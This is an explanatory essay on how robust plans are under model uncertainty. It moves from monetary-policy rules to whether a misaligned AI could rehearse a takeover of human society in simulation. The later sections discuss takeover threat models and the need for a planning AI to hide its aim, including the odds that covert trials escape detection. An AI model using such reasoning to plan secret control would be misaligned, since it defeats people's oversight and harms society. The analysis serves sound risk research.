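Some past data remain useful despite the Lucas critique. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2005) examined why many estimated relations in the United States had seemed stable although the central bank had changed its behaviour. It found that, in plausible models, policy changes of the size seen in the past would shift those relations only slightly. Past data therefore provide better evidence about a modest change to an existing rule than about a completely new institution.

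### One interest-rate rule in several economies

Economists responded to Lucas by building models in which people form expectations, but they disagreed about how people do this. Some therefore looked for interest-rate rules that work in several rival models. This goes beyond varying parameters, because the models have different equations.

The best-known rule comes from John Taylor, who proposed it in 1993:

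interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy produces more than it can sustain. With no gap, the rate is 4% at 2% inflation and 7% at 4% inflation. The rate rises by more than inflation does, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms.

Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, compared rules in four models of the US economy. The best simple rules started from the previous interest rate and adjusted it according to inflation and the output gap. Such a rule, tuned in one model, also did nearly as well as possible in the other three. More complicated rules gained almost nothing in the model they were tuned in and often did badly in the others, much like a robot policy that overfits one simulator.

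All four models, however, assumed that people look ahead and understand the central bank's rule. If people expect a small rate increase to be the first of several, long-term borrowing costs rise and spending falls immediately. If people base their expectations only on the past, the same rule can be disastrous. In a toy economy that illustrates this, inflation starts 2 points above target and falls each year by 0.4 points for every point by which the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) exceeds its neutral level. The table shows inflation's distance from target under three rules.

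| Rule | Start | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set afresh: 1.5 points for each point of excess inflation | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gradual: add half a point a year for each point of excess inflation | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 | −2.5 | −7.4 |
| Mixed: half the last rate, half the "set afresh" rate | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The gradual rule reacts too slowly. It keeps raising the rate after inflation has started to fall, then takes years to bring the rate back down, so the swings grow without limit. The mixed rule is slower than the first one but stable.

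Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, studied this conflict using three models, two in which people look ahead and one in which they do not. Rules that were best in one model could do very badly in another. But when the central bank cared about stabilizing both inflation and output, some moderately gradual rules did acceptably in all three. When it cared only about inflation, Levin and Williams found no such rule.

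They explained this by measuring how quickly results get worse in each model as a rule moves away from the best one for that model. If one model gives acceptable results under any rule that carries over up to 70% of the previous interest rate, and another does so under any rule that carries over at least 40%, a rule that carries over 50% works in both. If the acceptable ranges do not overlap, no rule works in both. A planner with rival models of a society could use the same check before looking for a robust plan.

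Outside the models, gradual rules have the advantage of relying less on the neutral rate, which nobody can observe. A bank that sets its rate afresh each time has to estimate the neutral rate, and in the toy economy, underestimating it by one point leaves inflation permanently 2 points above target. The purely gradual rule needs no estimate because it changes the rate whenever inflation is off target. Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, found that underestimating the size of such errors does much more harm than overestimating it, so they recommended gradual rules. People in their model look ahead, so the recommendation may not apply to an economy like the toy one.

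### An omission that all the models shared

Testing a rule in several models makes it safer only to the extent that the models differ in relevant ways. Most of the models in these comparisons had no bank failures or panics. Before 2008, researchers also generally believed that a central bank aiming for about 2% inflation would rarely have to cut its interest rate to zero, which is roughly as low as it can go. The US Federal Reserve reached that limit in December 2008 and stayed there for seven years.

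Chung, Laforte and colleagues (2012) asked in *Have We Underestimated the Likelihood and Severity of Zero Lower Bound Events?* why the fall in US output and interest rates was generally far outside the models' forecast ranges. Part of the reason was that models fitted mainly to the calm decades before the crisis made long periods of zero interest rates look very unlikely. Allowing for uncertainty about the parameters raised the estimated risk considerably. Wider ranges would therefore have given a better warning, but they would not have simulated what happened, because the shocks and mechanisms in the standard models could hardly produce such a long period at zero.

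The Federal Reserve could respond because no rule bound it. It bought large amounts of bonds to lower long-term interest rates, an option the simulated central banks lacked. Freedom to depart from a rule can also do harm. By the summer of 2021, US consumer prices were rising by about 5% a year. At that inflation rate, with no output gap, Taylor's formula gives an interest rate of 8.5%. The Federal Reserve judged that the inflation would pass and kept its rate near zero until March 2022, when inflation was above 8%.

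## Whether an AI system could rehearse plans for human society

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, might get only one attempt at taking control from people. It would have to plan for how millions of them would react, and a failed attempt could alert everyone else. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, kept its rate near zero for too long in 2021, but it saw new price figures every month and could correct itself. Researchers who study AI risk disagree about whether a misaligned AI could make its plan reliable by reasoning and simulation, or would first have to try things in the real world, where people could notice the failures.

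### Why early plans might fail in public

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In slides on the essay, Narayanan contrasts chess, where calculation is the limit, with medical research, where missing knowledge is. He and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good forecasting teams already learn nearly all they can from the available information. The writer Scott Alexander objects that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so people are unlikely to be near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability comes mostly from tools and training,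 and that AI will improve both. Kapoor's doubts about social prediction go back to his doctoral research, which he described to the Carnegie Endowment. In that research, he and Narayanan found major flaws in models meant to predict civil wars.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organizations, which takes time. He also expects clear warning signs before AI becomes very dangerous, if people measure the right things. But he accepts that "truly convincing simulations" would count strongly against his view.

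Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that an AI system could rehearse most tasks in simulation. He argues that the success of a product or campaign depends on preferences that people reveal only when they act, so the data do not exist until somebody tries. He compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, which takes about 12 hours. He prepares for weeks, but his plan is useless within minutes because the other players do something he did not expect. He also considers the objection that a capable system could learn as it goes, and replies that its developers would need real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one.

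That reply is too strong as a general rule. The cooking policies learned to adapt to strangers by practising with simulated partners, and people then scored higher with them. But their developers used real players to find out which training method worked best, and a kitchen with six possible actions is much simpler than an election.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models how much intelligence can speed up discovery. A system tests one idea at a time. With probability β it picks a good idea, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a share r of the ideas are good. Then

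chance that a test succeeds = β + (1 − β)r

If 10% of ideas are good, a system with β = 0.9 succeeds in 91% of tests and one with β = 0.1 in 19%. Suppose a plan needs 20 discoveries about how people behave, and each test takes three months. The system with β = 0.9 needs about 22 tests, which take five and a half years, while the system with β = 0.1 needs about 105 tests, which take 26 years. Even a system that always picked correctly would need 20 tests, which take five years.

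This floor follows from Luuk's assumption that every discovery needs its own test, which the other side denies. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, and that tests can be very fast in purely digital settings. He replies that a theory becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it, as with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But a planner can act on an unconfirmed theory, and the plan may work if the theory is true. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the more modest claim that extra reasoning has diminishing returns in the real world, which leaves open how much a very capable system could still gain.

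### Why thinking might replace trials

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the book's website, they concede that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. But they expect the delay to be much shorter than it seems, because a capable system could find the answer in data it already has, replace a slow test with a faster one, or run many rough tests at once.

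Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is general relativity. Astronomers first tested Einstein's theory on new data during a solar eclipse in 1919, more than three years after he completed it. Yudkowsky and Soares say careful thinkers did not need to wait for that test, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. They add that GPS satellites could keep time with or without Einstein's correction, so the engineers didn't have to settle the question before launch.

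The last method on the list is very close to domain randomization. A planner can skip the tests and build something that works under all ten of its best guesses about reality. The same source also cites robots that learned from "pure simulation".

These examples are all physical and apply only partly to society. A theory about a society can change how its people behave, whereas Einstein's theory had no effect on Mercury's orbit. The satellite engineers had two known possibilities, but ten independent yes-or-no questions about a society have 1,024 combinations of answers. If all were equally likely, ten different guesses would have about a 1% chance of including the right one. Ten guesses might still be enough if most of the questions made no difference to the plan. The robots are weaker evidence than they appear, because their designers used well-tested physics and many real trials to find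 out which simulations worked.

Cotra adds two arguments that do not depend on physics. The first is that practice in games, code and other simulated tasks might transfer so well that a system needs 10,000 examples from real work instead of 10 million, figures she uses to illustrate what AI companies hope for. The second is that regulation and customers' caution, which slow useful applications, would not slow harmful ones in the same way. A reply to the book in Lawfare leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity and what would happen before the first superhuman system exists.

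### What chaos rules out

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that some predictions are impossible at any level of intelligence. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so better measurements extend a forecast only slightly:

extra steps = ln(k)/ln(g)

where k is how many times more precise the measurement is, and g is how much the error grows per step. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* quotes a growth of about five times per collision for a pinball. Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely would therefore extend the forecast by only eight or nine collisions.

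AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses chaos to question stories in which an AI makes one remark that starts a long chain of events and ends as the AI intended. The objection is strong if human behaviour is chaotic in the relevant way. Heninger and Johnson think some important parts of it probably are, but describe the question as partly unsolved.

Chaos is a much smaller problem for a planner who samples many possible futures than for one who relies on a single forecast. Weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, but past records still show what July is usually like. Heninger and Johnson agree that in simple chaotic systems one can predict the statistics and generate realistic examples, which is all that domain randomization needs. They add that in more complicated systems the statistics also change unpredictably, which makes the samples unreliable. A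 society may be in this condition just after a revolution or the arrival of a new technology.

Replies to the essay mostly say that a planner can avoid the unpredictable parts. A LessWrong comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests asking for plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. A discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball* notes that good players similarly try to keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument would also prove that humans can't plan, and that control can replace prediction. For example, vibrating a double pendulum fast enough holds it upright. Similarly, a city can close a road without predicting which drivers would have used it, but the city already has the authority to do so, which a planner trying to gain control would lack.

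### The best case for randomized rehearsal

Domain randomization strengthens the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares because it can replace ten guesses with millions. A planner also doesn't need to forecast well to find a robust plan. Suppose a charity wants a vaccination programme to survive an election that nobody can predict. If the charity works with only one party, the programme has a 95% chance of surviving if that party wins and a 20% chance if it loses. If the charity works with both parties, the chance is 80% either way. A perfect forecaster could always pick the winner and reach 95%, so knowing the result in advance would add only 15 percentage points. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limits of political forecasting, AI could still become much better than people at planning.

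Simulated trials also require few resources, so a planner can search many plans for ones that depend on few social facts. These plans are safer because fewer ranges have to contain the true values. A plan can also change as it runs, so its assumptions don't all have to be correct at the start.

Opposition may make one part of the problem easier. In a two-player contest with fixed rules, a sound strategy holds up against any opponent, so the planner doesn't have to learn the other side's habits as a cooking partner does. But real conflicts have no fixed rules or complete list of moves, and they usually involve more than two parties.

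### Why more simulation may not be enough

Quickly testing many plans in a simulator can also make a bad plan look excellent. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would each succeed half the time in reality, and the simulator's error for each plan follows a bell curve with a typical size of 10 percentage points. The best-looking plan will appear to succeed about 82% of the time. With a million plans, that figure rises to about 99%, though the plan's true chance of success is still 50%.

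Real plans differ in quality, so searching does help. If their true chances of success vary as much as the simulator's errors do, about half of the top-scoring plan's lead over the average plan is real. Drawing many versions of the simulator averages out errors that differ between versions, but not those that all versions share, such as a missing process. The planner needs real data to measure the shared errors. In Reed's example from programming, human maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the AI-written changes that an automatic grader had accepted.

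*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) describes simulation as especially valuable where real experiments are infeasible, unethical or too expensive. Simulations are also hardest to check in those cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends using simulated societies to generate hypotheses and try out experiments in advance, not to replace field experiments.

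People's reactions are a further problem. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a system exploits patterns in past behaviour, it gives others a reason to change that behaviour. Individuals change their habits, organizations rewrite their rules, and developers retrain competing AI systems. The more aggressively the system exploits a pattern, the sooner the pattern disappears. In the paper's extreme case, an AI can predict everything except how the world responds to the AI itself.

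Trivedi and colleagues also observe that developers can update an AI system in days, while organizations may take months to respond, so a fast planner could have an advantage at first. The advantage would be smaller against other AI systems. Narayanan similarly argues that if one copy of an AI is good at running a company, the company's competitors can use copies too. A planner could simulate such opponents, but it would have to guess how capable they are and what they would try. Adapting during use would not help much if an early mistake were irreversible.

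### How hiding the aim limits testing

Unlike city planners and fisheries managers, a planner whose aim people would oppose has to hide that aim, and any real trial might reveal it. If each trial carried a 5% chance of exposure, the planner would get through 20 trials undetected 36% of the time. The published comparisons for the Rubik's cube hand alone took about 140 real trials, and at the same risk the planner would get through that many undetected less than 0.1% of the time.

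An AI system would learn little from a few trials. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of about 55%. The trials that attracted the least attention would also be the least informative, because they would show how people treat a system they trust, while a plan to take control depends on how people behave once they have stopped trusting it. The university's emergency team had the same problem when it used an ordinary graduation to learn about a bomb threat.

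Secrecy also prevents people from correcting the planner. The emergency team knew what the simulation was for, so they could point out that the simulated ceremony had no aisles and no volunteer coordinators. A hidden planner could not show its simulator to the people it was simulating and ask what was missing.

A plan could still succeed on the first attempt. People have succeeded at coups and surprise attacks that they could not fully rehearse. A planner could also draw on many public records of past conflicts, though these describe how people reacted to other people under earlier conditions. The argument also depends on the planner's judgement. A system that trusted its simulator too much would be more likely to act early and fail, while one that understood the simulator's weaknesses might wait.

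Even a visible failure helps only if people recognize what they have seen and can recover from it. Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how much warning to expect. Narayanan thinks progress will be gradual enough for people to build defences against weaker systems first. Cotra worries that companies will develop very capable systems mainly in-house, so outsiders will see few earlier versions. Both support requiring companies to disclose more about how they use AI internally.

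### Plans that people would welcome

Most of these obstacles are smaller when people want the plan to succeed. A city can announce an evacuation drill in one district, ask residents what went wrong, correct the simulator and try again elsewhere. Residents have reason to report problems such as a locked gate. If the drill fails, the city can stop, having lost little but some goodwill. An AI system that helped design such a drill would get real data that a planner working in secret lacks, and the people affected could judge its advice before relying on it.

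Many public measures fall in between. A new tax may have majority support while the people who would pay most look for ways around it. The government can pilot it openly, but some of those affected will hide information or behave differently during the pilot. The pilot's results will then be more reliable for supporters than for opponents.

People can also be harmed by plans they welcome. Trivedi and colleagues describe a scenario in which radiologists come to rely on AI diagnoses and gradually lose the skill to catch the AI's errors. This harm doesn't require a secret plan or an accurate simulation of society, so evidence that hidden plans are hard to rehearse is no reason to worry less about harm that builds up through ordinary, accepted use.

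### Measurements with real people

*General Social Agents* (2025) tested how well simulated people predict real choices in unfamiliar situations. The simulated people were AI agents that their designers based on social-science theory and tuned on data from related games. The designers fixed the agents' settings and registered the whole experiment before collecting any human data. The test used eight new games in which people chose between two options that affected three players' payoffs.

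The tuned agents' predictions of the share of people choosing a given option were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with about 26 for untuned agents. In five of the eight games, the tuned agents did at least as well as both the untuned agents and a version built without theory. This shows that tuning on one set of situations can help in another, which a planner would need. But a 21-point error is large enough to mispredict whether a majority will choose an option. If 60% of people choose it, the prediction could be 39%.

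The experiment measured prediction, so it does not show whether a plan based on such agents would work. The investment and flower games came closer to testing a plan, and several of their rules worked in real groups. But the players could not organize against a rule they disliked.

A more informative test would use an ordinary task in a real organization. Narayanan suggests developing a practical ability, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, mostly in the laboratory and then testing it outside. To test social planning, an AI system could design a new appointment system for a group of clinics using only simulations and past records. Researchers would record its plan and predictions before the trial, then randomly assign each clinic to the AI's plan, a plan by experienced staff, or the existing system. If the AI's plan did best on the first attempt,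 and did so again in other organizations, that would be direct evidence that rehearsal can replace some real trials. Because the participants would have agreed to take part, the test would provide little evidence about plans that people had reason to resist.
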